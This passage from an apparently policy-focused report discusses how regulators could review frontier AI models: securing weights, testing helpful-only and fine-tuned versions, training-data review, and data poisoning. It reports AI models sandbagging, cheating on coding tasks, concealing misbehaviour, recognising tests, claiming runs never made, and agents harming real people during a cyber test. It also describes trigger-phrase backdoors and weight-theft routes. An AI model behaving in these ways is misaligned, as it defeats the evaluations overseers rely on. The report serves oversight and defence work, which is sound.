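Linking the weights to the training data is harder. If a developer gives reviewers only part of its training data, as Huawei gave Banbury only part of its code, the reviewers cannot detect the omission by rebuilding the model. They would have to repeat the whole training run at enormous cost, and small differences in how the computers carry out the calculations could still produce different weights. A reviewer who finds nothing hazardous in the supplied data therefore still needs separate evidence that the company trained the model on that data and nothing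 else.

Banbury's two-year cycle would not work for AI models either. It suited equipment that stays in networks for many years, but an AI company may replace a model within months. A permanent AI centre would need reusable tools ready for each new version. HCSEC invested heavily in such tools, and its Oversight Board credited them with making HCSEC's reviews deeper and faster.

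## Keeping model weights safe inside government systems

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights needs only enough computers to run them, whereas a thief who took Huawei's source code from Banbury would still have needed factories to make a base station. A regulator's copy of the weights is therefore much more dangerous to hold than a supplier's code.

### What a second copy adds

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A network link that carries one gigabit per second could move it in just over two hours, and it would also fit on a memory card.

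*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights are an attractive target. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also bypass every safeguard on the hosted service, because the company could not filter requests, close the thief's account or withdraw the model.

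RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had already leaked beyond recovery. Both leaks followed a developer's decision to share a model. One model was Meta's LLaMA, and the other came from the French developer Mistral, which said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems, which should worry a regulator that wants developers to share weights with it too.

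Giving the regulator a copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, even if the regulator guards its copy better than the company does. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights have a 5% chance of being stolen from the company in a given year and a 2% chance of being stolen from the regulator. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 6.9%. If the regulator's risk is 10% instead, the combined chance is 14.5%. A regulator that holds models from five developers is also a more tempting target than any one of those developers.

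A stolen model loses value over time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A thief's advantage over people using open-weight models may therefore last less than a year. But the advantage is greatest just before release, when a reviewer is most likely to have a copy.

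### Security levels and the attackers behind them

RAND defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a system should probably be able to stop. The levels draw on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, who sometimes disagreed sharply.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | RAND's rough picture of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days and up to $1,000 |
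| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion |

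The study identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also estimated which attackers could use each method. A system with excellent encryption can therefore still be at a low security level if a technician could walk out with a drive.

Leading companies' security levels in 2026 are hard to establish. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that this information is not public. Anthropic said the stricter standard it adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. That would put its target at roughly SL3. Other leading developers may have been at a similar level, though that is a guess.

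SL5 was still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers SL5 must withstand as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and the standard's first version only began to set requirements for data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND study, proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

Government facilities vary at least as much. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has guarded secrets from foreign states since the 1940s, and few regulators have a comparable facility. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so at least one developer was willing to trust a government site with frontier weights.

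AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used AI models to attack a test version of its research platform. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' work and data, at a cost of less than £150. A basic commercial alarm detected nothing the autonomous agents did, although a more advanced system detected some of it.

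The test version contained no real data, but the live platform had the same flaws until AISI fixed them. A facility at SL3 should resist a malicious insider, so the platform probably fell short of SL3 before the fixes. AISI did look for the flaws and publish them, which few public bodies do.

### What intruders have taken from public bodies

No regulator is known to have lost a frontier model's weights. But several public bodies have lost other people's secrets, and those cases give some idea of what could go wrong.

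| Authority | How intruders got in | How long they had access | What they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed 2015 | A contractor's stolen login | About 11 months | Background-check records on 21.5 million people, along with personnel files and fingerprints |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2016 | A software flaw in its company filing system | At least five months | Thousands of files, including unpublished earnings |
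| European Medicines Agency (EMA), 2020 | Reportedly, a weakness in its two-step login | Reportedly more than a month | Documents on COVID-19 vaccines |
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), disclosed 2025 | A compromised email administrator account | Reportedly since mid-2023 | Reportedly about 150,000 emails, some on the financial condition of banks |

Security staff at OPM, the US government's personnel agency, began watching an intruder in March 2014 and expelled it in late May. A congressional investigation later found that a second intruder had entered on 7 May, using a contractor's login, and stayed until April 2015. An authority that finds and removes one intruder therefore cannot assume that its copy of the weights is safe.

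Hackers stole information that the SEC had little need to hold. Companies could send test filings to check that their documents would go through, and some of these contained real results. American authorities said traders used the stolen files to make at least $4.1 million from 157 earnings announcements. The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not realise until August 2017 that traders might have used the stolen information.

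The intruders who breached the EMA leaked some of the vaccine documents online. The agency said the intruders had first altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. A thief could also alter and leak a regulator's files on an AI model, and the regulator would find it hard to correct the record without publishing the originals.

The clearest example of a breach reducing a regulator's later access is at the OCC, which supervises national banks. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon limited the information they shared electronically with the agency after the breach. An AI developer under a voluntary agreement would have less reason to keep sharing than banks, which are used to intrusive supervision and depend on the OCC's goodwill.

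These four cases cannot show how often regulators lose secrets, because many agencies have had no known breach and some breaches probably remain secret. The cases also involved email and internet-connected systems, where no competent authority would put weights, so they are better evidence about ordinary government networks than about the special facilities a regulator could build.

### Whether governments already know how to do this

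Governments have kept nuclear weapon designs and the names of spies secret for decades, so they could presumably protect model weights too. They can vet staff, guard buildings and draw on intelligence about foreign hackers in ways that a private company cannot, as at Los Alamos.

Security can fail at intelligence agencies too. An internal CIA report estimated that in 2016 an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from the unit that built the agency's hacking tools. The upper estimate is equivalent to 34 copies of the trillion-weight model. The CIA discovered the loss only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material about a year later. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives.

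Weights are also harder to lock away than a weapon design, because reviewers have to run them on a large cluster of processors that needs technicians, software updates and spare parts. A government could build a secure cluster, but the agency that knows how to protect it may not be the one that reviews safety cases.

Companies have security failures too. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 attack in which thieves took login tokens from a trusted supplier's chatbot and used them to copy large amounts of data belonging to the supplier's customers.

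This weakens any claim that a regulator would be uniquely careless, but it does not support giving the regulator a copy, because the company keeps its own weights either way. The token theft is closer to the regulator's situation, because the attackers used a trusted outsider's access to get around the customers' own defences.

### Attackers with AI models

Cheap, capable AI attackers have made all these estimates less certain. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

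AISI then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

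The test was easier than a real theft in some respects. No defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions would perform. A state with its own model would have no such safeguards to overcome, and neither would a thief who had already stolen a helpful-only version.

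RAND's security levels depend partly on an attacker's budget. If a model can do for a few hundred dollars what used to take a skilled team several weeks, attackers who once threatened only SL1 systems may now threaten SL2 or SL3. Zero Energy does not correspond to a RAND level, so nobody can say exactly how much the threat to each level has grown, but an authority should not rely on a security rating from before these models existed.

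Ordinary precautions still matter. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One of the hacking tools used was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission, the only Western body with an explicit power to order access to frontier weights.

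### Protections for weights that an authority holds

By default, an authority should not hold a copy of a model's weights. An official who wants one should have to state in writing which safety claim the reviewers cannot check on site or through a remote interface. Someone outside the review team should then decide whether to approve the request, and any approval should expire on a fixed date.

A copy that passes this test needs an isolated facility with no internet connection, where staff cannot bring in phones or removable drives. Isolation is easier for a regulator than for a company. RAND points out that companies struggle to isolate their models because customers need them online at all times. A regulator has no customers, so it can accept a slower, less convenient system.

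A model can also cause harm while it is being tested inside the facility. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most evaluations after restricting internet access, monitoring tests in real time and reconsidering their design. A facility that holds its own copy of the weights should go further and give the model only a simulated internet. Tests that require real internet access can run on the company's systems.

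Limiting how fast data can leave the facility would slow a thief who got in. At 100 kilobits per second, copying out the terabyte model would take about two and a half years, while reviewers could still send out some 12,500 characters of text every second. A thief could halve the time by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. The authority should therefore base the limit on the size of a compressed copy and investigate any steady flow of data. Reviewers would have to analyse activations inside the facility, because recordings of them are often too large to send out.

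A bandwidth limit does not stop know-how from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some training methods. Reviewers who test the weights should therefore see only the company documents they need.

No one should be able to copy, move or alter the weights alone. Militaries use this kind of two-person control for nuclear weapons. In an AI facility, a second person on a separate system would have to approve each action, so one stolen login would not be enough. The rule must cover administrators too, since the intruders at the OCC used an administrator account.

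Authorities should vet contractors and data-centre technicians as well as reviewers. Vetting at Banbury typically took six months, longer than some AI models stay current, so an authority has to clear people before it knows which model they will examine. Vetting would not have stopped the CIA employee, who already had a clearance.

When the review ends, staff should delete the original copy, any fine-tuned versions and every backup. If they kept the files encrypted throughout, they can destroy the key first and the drives afterwards. The company can send someone to watch, but it still cannot verify that nobody made another copy, so staff should record every action involving the weights from the day they arrive.

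The law should also make the government liable if it loses the weights. The usual obstacle is sovereign immunity, which protects a state from being sued without its consent. Victims of the OPM breach could sue partly because a privacy law waived that immunity. The government and its contractor settled in 2022 for $63 million, about $3 for each person whose background-check records were stolen. The privacy law protects personal records, so an AI statute would need its own waiver.

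Damages may not make officials much more careful, because taxpayers cover the cost. An agency that lost a model could also be barred automatically from holding copies until outside inspectors had approved its security. This would hurt the agency directly, but it could tempt officials to hide a breach. Prompt reporting should therefore be a separate legal duty, with personal penalties for concealment.

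### When the state misuses the weights

Even if nobody steals the weights, the government could misuse its own copy. A safety agency could use a helpful-only model to find weaknesses in foreign networks or search millions of private messages for critics of the government. The company can refuse such work, or at least notice it, when the model runs on its hosted service, but not when it runs on a government machine.

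Safety testing and national security already overlap. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre both had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The report does not suggest that either misused it. But an intelligence agency would want to use a reviewer's finding that a model can break into hardened networks.

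The testing centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has faced a similar problem before. In 2006 NIST published an encryption standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the NSA. Companies trusted the standard because it came from a civilian agency. Leaked documents later suggested that the NSA had built in a secret way to predict the generator's output. In 2013 NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later withdrew it.

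A law that limits the government's copy of the weights to safety review would help, but a later law can remove the limit. American census records were confidential until Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and people who had answered the 1940 census could not withdraw their answers. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer showed in 2007.

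A government can often get a capable model by buying access, negotiating for weights or running an open model that is a few months behind. A copy provided for safety review therefore adds the most risk when a company has refused a particular use, or when buying the model openly would attract scrutiny from legislators and the press. The government could then use the review copy to get around the refusal or avoid the scrutiny.

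The agency that reviews models should have no authority to transfer weights to the military, the police or an intelligence service, even at a minister's request. An independent inspector should hold the access logs and report to the legislature how many copies exist. The company should be told of any proposed new use in time to challenge it in court. Reviewers could still warn the security services that a model is dangerous, since that doesn't require handing over the weights.

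## Testing models without safeguards, earlier versions and fine-tuned copies

Reviewers can test for dangerous capabilities without holding a copy of the weights, but they usually need access to more than one version of the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version with normal safety training scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply, and then trained further in biology, beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the first version would have shown that it refused those questions, but not how well it could answer them.

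### Models without refusals

A reviewer who asks for a model "without safeguards" could get one with its external filters switched off but its refusal training in place, or a helpful-only model, which has neither filters nor refusal training. According to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Google gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro a version with the filters off, while OpenAI and xAI had given at least one evaluator a helpful-only or base model.

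Product names can add to the confusion, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states at one point that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", but Anthropic ran some automated weapons tests on a separate helpful-only version because models with ordinary training tend to refuse them. An authority should therefore list the filters and kinds of training it wants left out.

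Companies can object that a helpful-only model's scores may not apply to the model they release. Removing refusals takes extra training, which can damage other abilities. Wallace and colleagues found that, with some tuning, gpt-oss kept its scores on general benchmarks while its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell close to zero. A reviewer can check for damage by giving both versions the same harmless science and coding tests. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse, its low score on a dangerous task is weak evidence about the released model.

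That check could miss a model that gives deliberately poor answers to dangerous questions. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a model not to refuse might teach it to do this instead. Its scores on harmless tests would look normal, and only its dangerous abilities would seem weak.

### The complete system

A company may change its safeguards between the test and the release. In April 2026, after six hours of expert effort, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a method that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own tests confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify this. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of how well the final safeguards worked.

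The full system may also contain more than one model. When Fable 5.1's filters block a request, an older model may answer instead. Anthropic tested this arrangement and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures because the older model was less well aligned, though it was also less able to help with serious harm. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this effect.

### Earlier checkpoints

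Checkpoints let a reviewer connect a change in behaviour to a stage of training. Suppose the final model cheats on coding tasks. If the cheating first appears in the fourth checkpoint, the reviewer can request the tasks and rewards the company used between the third and fourth.

Earlier versions of a model are also useful when misbehaviour disappears. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR was somewhat reassured by this, because OpenAI had evidently been able to notice it. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says traditional pre-release testing cannot determine whether this has happened. A series of checkpoints might help by showing whether the misbehaviour faded gradually or vanished just after the company began to penalise signs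 of it.

An early checkpoint can also help reviewers design their tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that AISI based some of its scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5 on the behaviour of earlier versions. But findings from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model. The case for checkpoints also rests more on this kind of reasoning than on experiments, so an authority might begin by requesting one checkpoint from before each main stage of training and one from after it.

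### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of a model with published weights should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it. The same reasoning applies to a closed model if someone might steal its weights.

To test gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It used its best training methods to make one copy as capable as it could in biology and another in hacking. It compared both copies with rival open models and with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold.

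The biology copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. The hacking copy improved on the hardest competition problems by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

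These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They are good evidence of what a capable attacker could have done in 2025, but they do not set an upper limit on it. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also tested a near-final checkpoint instead of the release version. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the release added little risk.

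METR reviewed the study's methods without access to the modified models. OpenAI supplied a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. It improved the biology training and reran one test that METR had questioned. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it would not disclose the scores at which it would have classified the model as High risk. An outsider could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether the result fell below OpenAI's own limit.

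Companies can fairly object that letting reviewers fine-tune their models would reveal their training methods. Fine-tuning through an interface avoids most of this problem, but a basic interface may draw less out of the model than the company's best methods could. Alternatively, the company could use those methods to train the model to the reviewer's specification, then hand over the transcripts without disclosing the methods. The reviewer would then depend on the company to make an honest effort, but could run a smaller fine-tuning job independently as a check.

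### Drawing out abilities that a model hides

Fine-tuning is also the best available remedy for sandbagging. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good example answers often restored the full performance of password-locked models, sometimes even on tasks the examples did not cover.

In AISI's auditing game, training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' performance, but only when the answer came from the same kind of task as the test. Training the models to stop refusing did not work. A helpful-only model may therefore still be sandbagging, and a reviewer needs correct answers to the kind of task being tested. For a weapons test, an expert would have to write hazardous material and the authority would have to keep it secure. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, so the method may work less well on open-ended research.

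Limited time also affected the team's results. One model in the game hid its ability only on hacking tasks. The team initially put the chance that this model was sandbagging at 93%, but lowered it to 49% in the second phase after running out of time to train the model on a hacking example. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed the sandbagging.

Companies often use a quicker check, reading transcripts for signs of deliberate failure. Anthropic examined 500 transcripts from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests, and 300 from Mythos 5.1 itself on cyber tests. An AI grader found no meaningful sign of sandbagging. Anthropic calls this audit "lightweight", and there is reason to treat it as weak evidence, because AISI's red team in the game had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest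 mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness complicates the results from every version. Souly and colleagues had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety work, and found no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases with reasoning on and 26.5% with reasoning off. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

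Counting spontaneous remarks is a poor measure of how well a model can recognise a test. The newer Opus model remarked on being tested less often than Sonnet, but did slightly better when researchers asked the models directly to tell sabotage tests from real use. AISI also had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a count for GPT-5 would have missed any suspicion that appeared only in its reasoning.

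Realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests. AISI rebuilt the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and used this imitation to run ordinary programming tasks. The best model could tell these from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot because they rarely arise in normal work. A reviewer should ask for the tools and standing instructions that a company uses internally, because an accurate imitation depends on them.

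Later system cards show that the problem persisted. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of awareness of being tested "significant, and not always verbalized".

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates activations into written explanations. In one test, the model spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the explanations described the conversation as a graded exercise long before the model's visible reasoning raised the possibility. In a coding session, the model wrote that one strategy had won "in my runs", but the explanations indicated that it knew it had run nothing.

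A reviewer could use the second example even without the activations, because the session's records would show that no run took place, but the first example could not have come from the records. The explanations are another program's interpretation and may be wrong. Anthropic also applied the tool to transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early checkpoint, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour was.

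Raw chains of thought may become less informative as models get better at controlling what they write in them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at doing this when told to. A reviewer should still ask for the raw text, because it is easy to provide and often revealing, but should not treat reasoning that looks harmless as proof of good intentions.

### What evaluators received, and for how long

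The table shows some of the access that companies gave outside evaluators before release. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, it lists the best version and the longest time that any evaluator received, which may have gone to different evaluators.

| Model | Evaluator | What the company provided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Several, including METR | Early checkpoints, release candidates, and a helpful-only or base model | Over two weeks, up to three |
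| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | Queries with filters off | Over three weeks, up to five |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model | Over five weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Pre-release checkpoints | Under a week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire | Not stated |
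| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | Queries with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview | 10 business days |

METR had 10 days with Mythos 5.1, half the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. It used the time sensibly, running three small sets of tests, but this left it relying mainly on information from Anthropic for its assessment.

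Evaluators with good access can still fail to get a clear answer. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A reviewer who received only the scores might have reported any of the three with too much confidence.

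OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Even a leading evaluator can lose access from one version of a model to the next. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that, in one simulation, the share of runs with severely harmful actions had fallen from roughly 80% to about 30%. AISI had the experience to check that improvement but could not do so before release.

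### Keeping the most dangerous versions contained

Leaking a copy fine-tuned for biology or hacking would be even more dangerous than leaking a helpful-only model. That risk is a strong reason to keep both on the company's servers, but a much weaker reason to refuse reviewers access to them, because the company normally makes a helpful-only model for its own tests and those dangerous weights exist either way.

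Query access still carries some risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a code that lets software query a model. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. If the key had been for a helpful-only model, the attackers could have used that model until somebody noticed. Companies should make such keys expire quickly and work only from the reviewer's own machines, and should delete each fine-tuned copy once the reviewer has recorded the results.

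### Confirming that the tested model is the released one

Testers can substitute one version of a model for another without intending to deceive. Souly and colleagues used the public version of Claude Opus 4.5 in one comparison because the pre-release version was unavailable. They disclosed this and found the two versions very similar on other measures. A regulator needs a way to detect such substitutions even when testers do not disclose them.

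Cryptographic fingerprints do most of the work for the weights. The company can share a fingerprint freely, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The difficulty is proving which weights a distant server is running. Hardware attestation, the method used in secure enclaves, can help as follows:

1. The reviewer records the fingerprint of the weights before testing begins.
2. The company's public servers run software that the reviewer has examined, which computes the fingerprint again each time it loads a model.
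3. The chip signs a report that includes both the software's fingerprint and the result for the weights.
4. The reviewer requests these reports from servers chosen at random and compares them with the original.

Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint. Reviewers should test the compressed version, or at least check how the company produced it. Attestation across all of a company's servers would be far harder than the single-processor pilot with Google. Until it is practical, an authority could require a signed statement from the company, with penalties if the statement proves false.

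Comparing outputs needs no special hardware. The reviewer sends the same prompts to the tested model and the public one and looks for differences larger than chance would produce. Suppose the tested model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the public one 92%. With 1,000 prompts to each, the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a drop of half a percentage point would take about 16,000 prompts to each, even at the looser standard of two standard errors. The reviewer should use ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised the queries could route them to the approved model. For a product like Fable 5.1, the reviewer also needs to know which model gave each answer.

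After release, the authority needs rules for when to test again. A change to the weights could affect any claim about the model's behaviour, so it should trigger new capability and safeguard tests. A change to a filter mainly requires new attacks on the safeguards. If the company gives the model new tools or lets it act with less supervision, reviewers should repeat the relevant tests under those conditions, even if the weights have not changed.

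Fully reviewing every update would be impractical. The authority could instead run a short, secret set of tests on each update and order a full review if the results changed by more than a margin set in advance. It should compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, because a company could otherwise make many small changes, each within the margin, that add up to a very different model.

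## Reviewing training data measured in trillions of tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token, that is more than 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 375,000 years to read them all. Reviewers therefore have to choose which parts of a corpus to examine, and work out how much those parts can tell them about the rest. They could proceed in this order:

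1. Obtain an inventory of every source, with its size, its collection dates and the filters the company applied to it.
2. Search an index of the whole corpus for known hazardous passages and for questions from safety tests.
3. Read a random sample to estimate how common each kind of problem is.
4. Sample more heavily where problems are likely.
5. Test the filters on documents that reviewers have already classified.
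6. Check that the company trained the model on the data it has shown.

Reviewers need the inventory first because they can't notice a missing dataset unless they know the total. If the listed sources add up to 12 trillion tokens and the training logs record 15 trillion, the company has to explain the difference. It may have trained the model on some text twice, or it may have left something out, as Huawei did with its source code. In Europe, the Commission could request an inventory under Article 91.

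### Searching everything

Infini-gram, a tool that Liu, Min and colleagues published in 2024, can find a phrase among trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. It treats the corpus as one long string and lists every position in dictionary order of the text that starts there, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The program compares the phrase with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. For 15 trillion tokens, this takes about 44 rounds. The index needs about seven bytes per token, or roughly 105 terabytes, which a frontier developer can easily afford to store.

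Reviewers could use such an index to check whether the training data contains questions from a safety test, or pages from a known weapons manual that the filters missed.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the training data for its own models, built OLMoTrace on infini-gram in 2025. OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the source documents within seconds. With a similar tool, a reviewer who got a dangerous answer from a helpful-only model could look for its source. A match would not prove that the model learned the answer from that document, and finding no match would prove even less, since the model could have learned the same facts from a paraphrase.

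Exact search also misses translations and anything the reviewer did not think to look for. An AI classifier can label every document by topic instead. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, labelling 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the classifier will make mistakes, so people still have to read some of the documents it flags and some of those it doesn't.

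### What a random sample can find

Reviewers can use random sampling without knowing where the problems are, and the arithmetic is the same as for random queries to a model. If a fraction *p* of the documents are bad and a reviewer reads *n* of them chosen at random, the chance of reading at least one bad document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a corpus of a billion documents, this gives:

| Bad documents in the corpus | Chance that 4,000 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
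|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.1% | 12 million |

A random sample of a few thousand documents is enough to estimate how much of a corpus is pornography, but almost useless for finding something that occurs a few hundred times. If reviewers sample 4,000 documents from a corpus of a billion and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 750,000 documents in the corpus are bad. Reading 12 million documents at five minutes each would take 500 years of full-time work.

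The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

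The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

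In a second experiment, closer to what a safety case has to rule out, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study does not prove that 250 documents could compromise a frontier model. Its largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of what Llama 3 used. Complex behaviour, such as stealing files when a certain company's name appears, may also need more examples than producing gibberish does. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a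 backdoor. A filter could probably also catch documents full of gibberish, though a serious attacker would write something less conspicuous. The study is still a good reason not to treat a low percentage of bad documents as evidence against sabotage.

### China's 4,000 items

China's current rules for checking training data are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Before collecting data from a website or other source, a company must check a random sample, and it cannot use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must repeat the check after collection and then filter all the data.

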